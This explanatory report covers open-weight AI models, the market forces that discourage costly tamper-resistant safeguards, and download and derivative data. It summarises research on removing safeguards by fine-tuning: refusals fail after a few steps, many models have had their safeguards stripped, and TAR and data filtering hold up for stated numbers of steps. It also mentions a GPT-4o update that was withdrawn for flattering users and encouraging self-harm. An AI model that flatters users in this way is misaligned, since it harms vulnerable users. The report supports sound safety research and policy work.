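# Competitive pressure against costly safeguards in open-weight AI models

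## What is an open-weight model, and what would a tamper-resistant safeguard change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are among the best known. Most developers of these models publish the weights but not the training code or data, so the common label "open source" is usually inaccurate. The developers compete for users, many of whom build other models and products from the ones they download.

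Several groups of researchers want these developers to build in safeguards that keep working after someone alters the weights. Such safeguards may make a model less capable or harder to adapt. If only one developer adopted them, it might lose users to its rivals, and anyone looking for a dangerous capability could still find it in the rivals' models. How serious this problem is depends on how people use open-weight models and how the safeguards affect those models.

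### How developers make a model and users remake it

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, divides training into stages. During pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous body of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. For example, it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned one, using examples of good answers and feedback on which answers people prefer. This can make the model much more useful. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*,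 a blog post he wrote while at OpenAI and published by January 2023, reports that people on average preferred an instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. For example, a firm that sells accounting software could download an open-weight model to help with customer support and train it on a few thousand old support tickets and the replies its staff wrote. The model would learn the product names, the usual faults and the house style. The firm could run the model on its own machines, without sending customer data to another company. It would also avoid the cost of pretraining, which together with the rest of development comes to hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

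With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the firm can leave the original model as it is and train a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model has a matrix of weights W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the saving in memory is a main attraction. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of these models, cites research in which a well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about 67 per cent of the compute.

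A derivative is a model made from another model's weights by fine-tuning, adapters, merging or similar changes. Its maker can publish it, and others can modify it again. Some developers release a model chiefly so that people will modify it. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, describes its open-weight model Inkling as not the strongest available but "a good open-weights base for customization", to be fine-tuned on the company's own training platform. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the freedom to modify open models as one of their most useful properties.

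### Where a safeguard can sit

A company that keeps a model's weights private handles every request on its own servers, so it can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also reverse a release. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the updated one excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have reversed.

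Users can run a downloaded model wherever they like. The developer can supply a filter with it, and the accounting firm may well want one, but a user who doesn't want the filter can leave it off. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that after release a determined attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss for harm, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A safeguard meant to restrain an unwilling user therefore has to be in the weights, which the user can change. Researchers call such changes "tampering" when they are aimed at a safeguard, and "tamper resistance" is the effort someone who has the weights needs to undo the safeguard.

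Refusal training, the most familiar approach, teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as those for illicit advice, but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can undo it easily. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal safeguards as breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small update of the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models already in circulation have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. The accounting firm could therefore weaken its model's refusals without meaning to.

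Tamper-resistant training tries to make the safeguard survive such treatment. In TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and simulates attacks on it during training. After each simulated attack, the procedure measures how well the safeguard has held and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. A separate term in the objective penalises any loss of ordinary ability, and the developer decides how much each term counts. The second term is needed because a model can resist tampering and still be useless, as it would if its weights were overwritten with random noise, an extreme case they mention. They report resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. For safeguards added after pretraining, however, Casper and colleagues put the best result that has held up under independent testing at around several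 hundred steps.

Developers who filter pretraining data intervene much earlier, removing selected material before the model can learn from it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text about hazardous biology. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a small classifier then checked some of those and restored the harmless ones. The filtered models stayed weak on biothreat-related questions through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of adversarial fine-tuning, over ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood in the same study. However, the models were small, and the multiple-choice questions used to test them are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could also still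 use hazardous information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge but do little against general tendencies such as toxicity. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which it was ineffective.

An attacker with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any of these methods, so the realistic aim is to make doing so harder and more expensive. It is unclear how far they can achieve this. Casper and colleagues observe that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but expect suitable training data to be the real obstacle; the relatively harmless research datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a good safeguard would stop casual misusers and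 slow down serious ones, unless they had an easier route, such as an equally capable model without the safeguard.

### The safeguard tax

AI safety researchers have long used the phrase "alignment tax" for the extra developer time, computing, money or loss of performance involved in making a system safe. Leike splits it into a performance tax, a development tax and a tax on time to deployment. For open-weight models, reduced fine-tunability belongs on the list too, because so many users take the model in order to change it. The safeguard tax is therefore the lost capability, reduced fine-tunability, extra compute and delay that a safeguard imposes on legitimate users and the developer.

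A loss of capability means the model does worse at something people legitimately want. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing a user needs to get back to the old standard. If the model now has to answer every question twice so that the user can keep the better answer, the tax is 100 per cent. Such losses can affect some users much more than others. A vaccine laboratory would notice a gap in the model's knowledge of virology on the first day, while the accounting firm would never notice it.

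Fine-tunability is how well and how cheaply a user can adapt the model to a new legitimate task. It is the property most obviously at risk from tamper-resistant training, because a method that obstructs harmful fine-tuning may also obstruct harmless fine-tuning.

The developer is the first to bear the extra computing and delay. The classifier in the filtering study used less than one per cent of the computing that training took, but the same researchers declined to test TAR partly because of its expense. A developer may also discover a mistake in a data filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. Because rivals release new models every few months, that delay could hurt the developer more than the computing bill.

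A tax can also be negative, as it was for instruction tuning, which customers wanted because it made models much more pleasant to use as well as safer. A tamper-resistant safeguard offers them less. The accounting firm bears part of the cost of a model that resists retraining for biological weapons but gains almost nothing directly, because the benefit goes to the public.

### The argument under test

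Leike made an early version of the market argument. If several companies have equally capable models and one accepts a performance tax on some capability, customers who care about that capability have a reason to move to a competitor. He concluded that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept significant taxes unless someone enforces a standard on all of them, and he thought even 10 per cent might be too much. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike called this only a correlation. Stable Diffusion's weights were also free to download, which might explain much of its popularity.

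He was writing mainly about models that companies serve from their own computers. For open-weight models the argument takes the form of a chain:

1. The safeguard costs something that users notice.
2. Users can move to a comparable model, meaning a rival open-weight model close enough in capability, size and licence to serve the same use, and they do move.
3. The developer minds losing them.
4. The developers of comparable models do not adopt the safeguard.

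If all four links hold, a developer that adopts the safeguard alone loses users to competitors, and the dangerous capability stays available in the models those users switch to.

Each link is an empirical claim that could fail independently of the others. The first would fail if a safeguard had small enough drawbacks, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no damage to unrelated abilities from filtering, at least in their small models. The second depends on how hard it is to switch models. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so the accounting firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new model. But it still owns the tickets, and repeating the work might take a few days.

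Whether a developer minds depends on why it publishes weights. Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service for its model, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the people who customise it. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models for research, not to compete with the best models of their size. The fourth link is also less certain than it may sound, because several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. By the time of the *Deep Ignorance* study, none had published enough detail for an outsider to judge how much they removed or how well it worked.

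Either part of the conclusion can also be true without the other. A developer loses ground only if all four links hold, but the dangerous capability stays available whenever a comparable model without the safeguard can be downloaded, even if no user leaves the safeguarded model. A rival's existing models matter as much as its future ones here, because nobody can recall weights after release. Conversely, a developer whose model is well ahead of every other open-weight model might lose many customers to weaker rivals and still keep the model's most dangerous abilities out of reach for as long as the lead lasts.

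## What do open-weight developers compete for, and how fast do users move?

Open-weight models are free to download, so a developer that loses users doesn't lose sales of the model itself. What it loses depends on why it published the weights.

### What a free model is for

Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, also runs a large cloud-computing business. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. Firms that build on Qwen need computers to run it, and Alibaba can rent them those computers. Alibaba has also announced plans to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026).

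Nvidia sells the chips that most open models run on. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published over 200 new open models in roughly the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes an August report from Hugging Face, gives this count and explains the releases as a way for hardware companies to show off their chips. Nvidia has also said that it intends to compete with China in open models. But a user who drops Nvidia's Nemotron models for Qwen will probably keep using Nvidia's chips, so the switch threatens Nvidia less than it would a developer whose income depends on the model.

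All the models that Thinking Machines Lab offers on Tinker, its fine-tuning platform, are open-weight, according to Hugging Face's spring report on open-source AI (2026). A customer who prefers a rival's model to the company's own Inkling could therefore stay with Tinker, if Tinker offers it.

OpenAI earns money from closed models that are stronger than gpt-oss. A free model can attract developers who later pay for a stronger one, but it can also satisfy customers who would otherwise have paid. Western organisations were looking for commercially usable alternatives to Chinese models, and Hugging Face counts gpt-oss among the efforts to supply them.

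Meta makes most of its money from advertising. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama did not threaten the company's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He also said Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. In February 2024, he had told investors that open releases also help Meta recruit, since researchers like to work on systems that many people will use.

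A company with any of these motives gains if other people build on its model by default, because each round of adoption makes the next easier. Suppose the accounting firm is choosing a model for its support desk. The developer's own files may be too big for the firm's one graphics card, but a volunteer has published a quantised copy, which needs less memory because it stores each weight with fewer digits. Someone else has written a guide to fine-tuning that model, and the software the firm wants to use already has settings for it. The firm chooses the model for those reasons, and if it then publishes an adapter or reports a bug in the software, the next firm has slightly less to do. Rai describes the same cycle, in which adoption leads to derivatives and the derivatives attract new users. Economists would call this a network effect.

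Outsiders do most of this repackaging. The AI Wire reported 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen's own team had published 54. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among sources of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth is a community account that publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen models. Independent developers accounted for 39 per cent of all downloads in 2025, up from 17 per cent before 2022, according to Hugging Face's spring report.

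A safeguard that obstructed fine-tuning would inconvenience these intermediaries first. The developer could then lose users who have never fine-tuned a model but rely on what the intermediaries publish.

### Counting users who do not pay

Most figures about this market come from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. It defines a download as any request, by a person or a program, to the service that hosts the model files. A hospital that fetches a model once and copies it to 500 machines adds one download, while a test server that fetches the same model every night adds 365 a year. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, drawing on Hugging Face's documentation, adds that some file formats and whole-repository downloads can lead to double counting.

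Automatic downloads can far outnumber downloads by real users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Its automated tests download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone still uses. To limit such effects, they count at most one download per user per day. For many of their results, they also ignore downloads more than a year after a model's creation, on the grounds that automatic requests dominate by then. The one-year cutoff makes sense for identifying newly popular models, but it also excludes people who keep using an old model, and measuring how many users stay with a model requires counting them.

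Derivatives are better evidence that someone has built on a model. Hugging Face lets an uploader record the parent model in a tag called base_model, which Lambert and Brand use to calculate each developer's share of new derivatives. They include only derivatives of models on their list that have more than five downloads, and leave out files that only repackage a model for local use. But the tag depends on the uploader, and Hugging Face's records often lack such details, so Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to fill them in for the most downloaded models. Hugging Face's records also omit private derivatives, such as a model trained on the accounting firm's customer complaints, which the firm would be unlikely to publish.

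The count also treats an adapter made in an afternoon the same as a thorough retraining of the whole model. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 derivatives for Qwen, of which 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fine-tuned models. Google has far fewer derivatives, 74,703, but more fine-tuned models, 32,433. Google's figure may well include many derivatives of older models that classify or compare text, so it does not show that Google is ahead among chat models. Still, much of Qwen's lead consists of adapters, which take the least work to make and replace.

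OpenRouter, a service through which customers can send requests to many companies' models, counts the tokens each model handles, so it measures use rather than downloads. Lambert and Brand had OpenRouter figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, so a developer with a share of zero in their data may still have customers there. Longpre and colleagues also examined OpenRouter but judged Hugging Face downloads more reliable. They found OpenRouter's users and range of models limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people cannot get through an interface elsewhere.

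Raw counts also favour small models, which are cheap to run and which automated tests load often. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for this by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is model m's total downloads t days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest total at that age among leading models in the same size class, b. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than that tenth-placed model. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest total for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so its score was 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B had 3.1 million downloads at the same age but scored 14.9, because the tenth-highest total for models with 100 to 250 billion parameters was only about 207,000.

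A model's score can fall without users leaving. MiniMax M2.1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 4.16 a week after release and 0.78 after 90 days, even though its downloads rose from 93,000 to 372,000 over the same period. Its score fell because the download count it is measured against rose faster.

### Three totals for Qwen

These differences in method explain much of the confusion over Qwen's size, for which three very different totals are in circulation.

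| Who counted | Downloads | What the count covers | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, as reported by Rai | over 3 billion | period and platforms unclear | over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face in August 2026, as quoted by iXBT and Constellation Research | 2.045 billion | Hugging Face only, 2026 to date | 151,448 |
| Lambert and Brand | 942 million | selected language models on Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | they give a share of new derivatives |

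Rai gives Alibaba's 3 billion downloads as the total for the past six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from China's trade-promotion council, calls it a cumulative total across all platforms, including the Chinese site ModelScope. Three billion looks low for a cumulative total. Hugging Face alone counted about 2 billion downloads in 2026, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads of the small Qwen2.5 models there during 2025. Together these make about 2.8 billion, which leaves little for ModelScope, other Qwen models in 2025 and all earlier years. But if Rai is right, other platforms must have supplied around a billion downloads in half a year. It is hard to tell which account is correct without a breakdown from Alibaba.

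Lambert and Brand's total is lower at least partly because they stopped counting in March, left out models that do not generate text, and removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025. They counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026. At that rate, seven months would total about 1.1 billion, roughly half of what Hugging Face reported for the year to August. Faster growth after February and Hugging Face's wider range of models must account for the rest, in unknown proportions.

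Counts of derivative models depend just as much on definitions. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, but over 200,000 if it included everything with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's count of 300,000 may use a similarly broad definition or include other platforms.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), puts the newest count of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000. The count comes from Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November 2026, and fits the August figures well. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in mid-August, and Hugging Face then reported 180 to 210 new ones a day, a pace that would have brought the total to between 171,000 and 174,000 by the end of November. So Qwen still seems to be gaining derivatives at a steady rate.

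Comparisons between developers are more reliable when one organisation has counted all the downloads. In Hugging Face's figures for 2026, Qwen had about nine times as many downloads as Meta, which had 227 million. In Lambert and Brand's cumulative count, Qwen had only twice as many as Llama. Cumulative totals include the years when Meta led the market, so they change slowly when users switch.

### How quickly the leaders changed

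In December 2023 the French company Mistral AI had the largest share of new derivatives, 57 per cent. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024, after the release of Llama 3 and 3.1, and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Lambert and Brand, the source of all these figures, date the start of Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and dismiss an earlier jump in June as mostly spam.

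The 69 per cent may overstate Qwen's usual share, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe steadier shares from May 2025 onwards, with Qwen at 40 per cent or more and growing slowly, and Meta and Google at about 10 per cent each. Even so, the market had had three leaders in little more than two years. Mistral and Meta gained more tools and derivatives from being the default, as the network effect would predict, but they still lost the lead.

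Shares on OpenRouter changed much faster. Meta's models handled 37.4 per cent of the tokens that Lambert and Brand could see in January 2025. By August the figure was zero because Meta no longer had a model in the monthly top ten, though it may still have had a small share. DeepSeek's share reached 75.6 per cent in June 2025 and fell to 31.1 per cent by January 2026. By then Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent with MiMo-V2-Flash, released only the previous month.

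The monthly figures count each derivative once, when its maker uploads it, so Meta's falling share doesn't show how many users left Llama. A firm that built on Llama in August 2024 counts towards Meta's 44 per cent for that month but is not counted in later months, whether or not it stays with Llama. If newcomers chose Qwen and every existing Llama user stayed, Meta's share would still fall sharply.

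The market was also growing quickly, with cumulative downloads of the models Lambert and Brand tracked rising sixfold in the year to March 2026. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads. Over the next six months, Llama gained about 152 million downloads and Qwen about 617 million. Meta lost its lead mainly because Qwen took most of the growth. OpenRouter's figures are a better measure of switching because they track each month's use, but they also combine the effects of users leaving and new users arriving.

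None of these figures shows why users chose as they did. Several explanations fit at once:

- The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in Arena, a public ranking based on blind comparisons, in December 2024. Lambert and Brand suspect that a small lead in quality produces a large lead in adoption, because users tend to pick the best model available.
- Hugging Face's August report, as The AI Wire summarises it, credits Qwen's frequent releases, its wide range of sizes and its permissive Apache 2.0 licence.
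- Meta released few models after Llama 4 in April 2025, and its use on hosting platforms collapsed after that release.

Nobody has separated these effects or isolated the effect of a safeguard. The figures therefore show that large shifts can happen within months, but not whether users would leave over a 2 per cent loss of capability or only over a 20 per cent loss. Lambert and Brand's suspicion is the worrying one for a developer considering a safeguard, because it implies that even a small loss could drive away many users. But it rests on the timing of two trends, and the licences and the range of model sizes also changed over the same period.

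Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models developed in their own region, partly because those models handle their languages better. A German firm that wants to avoid Chinese models has fewer alternatives than the rankings suggest. Government decisions could also affect adoption. iXBT mentions possible restrictions by Beijing on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models, which would hurt Qwen's international reach. Early in 2026, *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called it impossible overall for anyone to overtake Qwen in adoption that year. The figures up to November are consistent with that, but people might have said the same of Meta in the autumn of 2024.

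### How much stays where it is

Despite this movement, no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's coverage of Hugging Face's August report. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months.

That figure is weaker evidence about chatbots than it seems, because it is for an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Programs fetch such models automatically, so many of the requests may come from code that nobody has looked at in years. A company that has used an embedding model to index a million documents also has a good reason to keep it. Numbers from two different models are not comparable, so the company would have to process every document again with the replacement. Users of a language model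 have no such index to rebuild. Models from 2026 had also had only a few months to be built into other people's software.

Llama is a more relevant example. Praas and colleagues counted over 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 during 2025, although Meta had released both in 2024 and stronger rivals were available for much of the year. Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026, so the two clearly counted differently, and some of the downloads were surely automatic. Llama's steady share of new derivatives, about 10 per cent, is stronger evidence of continued use, because someone chose to start each of those projects from a Llama model while Meta was releasing little that was new.

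Hugging Face's spring report, by contrast, seems to suggest that users move quickly. It found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, with interest peaking almost immediately and then slowing. But 85.6 per cent of models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to The AI Wire. The average therefore mostly reflects brief curiosity and is a poor guide to how long a company keeps using a successful model it has deployed.

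### Who can move easily

Customers of hosted models, which another company runs and customers use over the internet, can switch most easily. On a service such as OpenRouter, they may only need to change the model's name in a settings file and check that their usual prompts still work. The rapid changes in Meta's, DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's shares on OpenRouter are consistent with this, although the service probably attracts people who want to switch and so overstates how often the average customer does.

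These customers also have many models to choose from. By mid-2026, the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers, including Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reported in *中國開源模型超車美國 全球下載占比41%、熱門前六全包*. Some competing models are very close in ability. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both solved 69 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report. If a safeguard lowered either model's score by a few points, a programmer could immediately find an open-weight replacement.

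Few people can run the largest models on their own machines, so most use them through hosting services, where switching is easy. Models above 100 billion parameters account for only 1 per cent of all downloads ever made on Hugging Face. DeepSeek, the leader among the very largest models, had a far bigger share of OpenRouter's tokens than of downloads. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, as seems likely, the models that most need a safeguard are also the ones whose users can leave most easily. Those users would care if a safeguard made the model less capable, but most would not notice if they could no longer fine-tune it.

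Switching models takes fine-tuners a moderate amount of work. The accounting firm would have to retrain its adapter on the old support tickets, test the result and perhaps adjust its software. Upgrading to the next generation of the same family would involve most of the same work, since it generally requires a new adapter too. At that point, moving to a rival's model would take only a little more work than upgrading. Fine-tuners are therefore likely to reconsider their choice when they start a project or upgrade, and to keep the same model in between. Meta's share of new derivatives took about 18 months to fall from 44 to 11 per cent, whereas Meta disappeared from OpenRouter's top ten in seven months. The slower decline is consistent with this pattern, although these figures mostly track new projects and cannot show how many existing ones moved.

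Fine-tuners are also the users most likely to notice when a safeguard makes a model harder to adapt. They can check this with little effort by fine-tuning the model on a small sample before committing to it.

Users who have built a model into a product, device or internal system are probably the slowest to move. They may have chosen hardware to suit it, and a bank or hospital may have to repeat its safety and legal checks for a replacement. They may also have struggled to get the first model working. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports a survey by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in which 79 per cent of developers used open models. Only 51 per cent of those who used open models had got them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla attributes the gap mainly to operational tools and trust, not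 to the quality of the models. Developers who have solved these problems once have a reason to avoid facing them again. Evidence about this group is the thinnest, however, because a large installation may be counted as a single download, with no further record when its owner keeps or replaces the model.

Nobody can recall the weights, so these users never have to upgrade. For them, a newly safeguarded model may compete most closely with the same developer's previous release, which they already have and know how to use. Even if the developer lost none of them to a competitor, they might keep using the older model instead of moving to the safer one.

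## How much capability do tamper-resistant safeguards cost?

Researchers have measured capability losses ranging from almost nothing to most of a model's general knowledge. The loss depends largely on when the developer adds the safeguard. Methods that retrain a finished model have tended either to damage it or to protect it only weakly. Filtering the pretraining data has so far reduced capability far less, but the evidence comes from small models that few customers would choose.

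### What TAR gives up for resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. They made separate versions to suppress knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Each version starts with an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal response to text on the hazardous subject. This hides the knowledge, but fine-tuning can bring it back. The main stage of training then looks for weights, θ, that make the following sum as small as possible:

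a · E[R(attack(θ))] + b · L(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. R is a penalty that grows as the unwanted ability returns, and E averages R over simulated attacks. L is a penalty for damage to ordinary ability. The numbers a and b set how much each penalty counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1.

Training repeats three steps:

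1. An inner loop fine-tunes the current model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals during this attack, the procedure tests the altered model on other hazardous text and calculates which changes to the weights would reduce R.
3. An outer loop goes back to the weights from before the attack and applies those changes to them, along with changes that reduce L.

The last step of TAR relies on the assumption that a change that helps at the attacked weights will also help at the original ones. TAR uses this shortcut because, with billions of weights, it is impractical to calculate exactly how a change made now would affect the model 64 updates later.

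Tamirisa and colleagues found that R worked better when it rewarded uncertainty than when it maximized the attacker's training error. Under the uncertainty version, the attacked model should treat every possible next word in a hazardous text as about equally likely, and the attacker's error eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. When R maximized the error directly, the error jumped in the first few steps of the attack and then fell back. L combines the usual error in predicting ordinary text with a penalty for any change in the model's internal activity on that text.

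Even with L in the sum, the model lost a good deal of ordinary ability. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25 per cent. The score fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent for the biology version, from 68.2 to 56.5 for chemistry and from 68.2 to 60.7 for cybersecurity, an average loss of 10.6 points. The scores exclude subjects related to each hazard, so the losses are in unrelated fields and would affect the accounting firm as much as a laboratory.

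In return, the biology version scored 28.1 per cent on questions about hazardous biology, down from 70.5. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, its score averaged 35.2 per cent. Four other methods in the same comparison each reduced general ability by only about 2 points, but the attacks brought their scores on the hazardous questions back up to between 61 and 66 per cent.

More than half of the biology version's loss came from the initial safeguard. Used alone, it lowered the general score by 7.6 points, and the simulated attacks lowered it by another 5. A gentler initial safeguard might therefore reduce TAR's capability loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues left out the initial safeguard, the model kept more of its general ability and resisted attacks about as well, but it answered 47.3 per cent of the hazardous questions before any tampering.

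TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. The model's score on MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of ten, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. After tampering, the protected model complied with 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. Few developers would accept a noticeably worse chatbot in exchange for that reduction.

The safeguard is also less resistant to tampering than first reported. Tamirisa and colleagues originally reported that it withstood 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They later discovered that their ordinary training data contained a lot of hazardous material, and that a software bug had made some test attacks too similar to those used in training. After they corrected both problems, the safeguard held consistently for 500 steps, but by step 1,000 its resistance varied from run to run.

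Protecting one model takes 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps each, or 48,000 steps in total. Tamirisa and colleagues ran them on eight Nvidia A100 chips, a small cluster for a company that pretrains its own models. They still had to limit the computing they used, for example by testing the model at several points along one attack instead of running many separate attacks. They expect the overhead to be an obstacle for larger models. Longer simulated attacks gave better protection, so a developer that wanted more resistance would also need more computing.

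### What filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from a list of 6,178 technical terms. They used a large language model to extract terms from 15,231 scientific papers on hazardous biology, and kept those that appeared often in these papers relative to other biology papers. About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the listed terms and went straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discards all the other documents, while the milder version uses a small classifier to decide which of them to keep.

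In one test, the keyword list found 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A page of advice on vaccinating transplant patients could easily contain both, and the stricter filter would then remove it.

The keyword list flagged 8.4 per cent of about 410 million web documents, or roughly 35 million. When O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier discard only documents it judged more likely hazardous than not, the share fell to 0.9 per cent. By that standard, about nine in ten of the documents the keyword list removed were harmless. They chose to remove too much because they were more worried about missing hazardous documents.

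Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with extra scientific text and examples of instructions. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models read some of the remaining text more than once. The results for three versions of the filter were as follows, in per cent:

| Filter | Questions on hazardous biology | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
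|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The four general tests are MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The set of hazardous biology questions excludes those that other models could answer from the answer options alone, but random guessing would still get 25 per cent right.

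The largest fall in MMLU across all the versions was 1.8 points. Some of that may be knowledge the filter was meant to remove, because the MMLU figure here includes virology and other biology subjects. Two of the filtered models did better on average than the unfiltered one, but this is weak evidence that filtering improves a model, because most of the gain came from one reading test, on which the score rose from 47 to 54 per cent. Without that test, all the averages are within a point of each other. Separately trained models usually differ by small amounts anyway, so the results are consistent with no loss or with a loss of a point or two.

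Filtering's advantage over TAR, which lost 12.6 points, is smaller than it looks because the filtered models started from a lower baseline. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of a standard set of questions on hazardous biology, when its MMLU score was only 20 points above guessing. The stricter filter removed about 9 per cent of that margin, while TAR removed about 30 per cent of the margin of a much stronger model. By this measure, filtering still loses much less capability than TAR, but by a factor of about three instead of seven.

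It also withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas TAR held reliably for only 500. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR themselves, both because of the expense and because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

By the researchers' calculation, the most thorough use of the classifier added 0.83 per cent to the arithmetic operations needed for training, and using it only in the final phase added 0.61 per cent. The overhead looks higher when measured in machine time. A complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Filtering therefore took about 18 per cent as many chip-hours as training, although some chips may have been idle for part of the run, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors.

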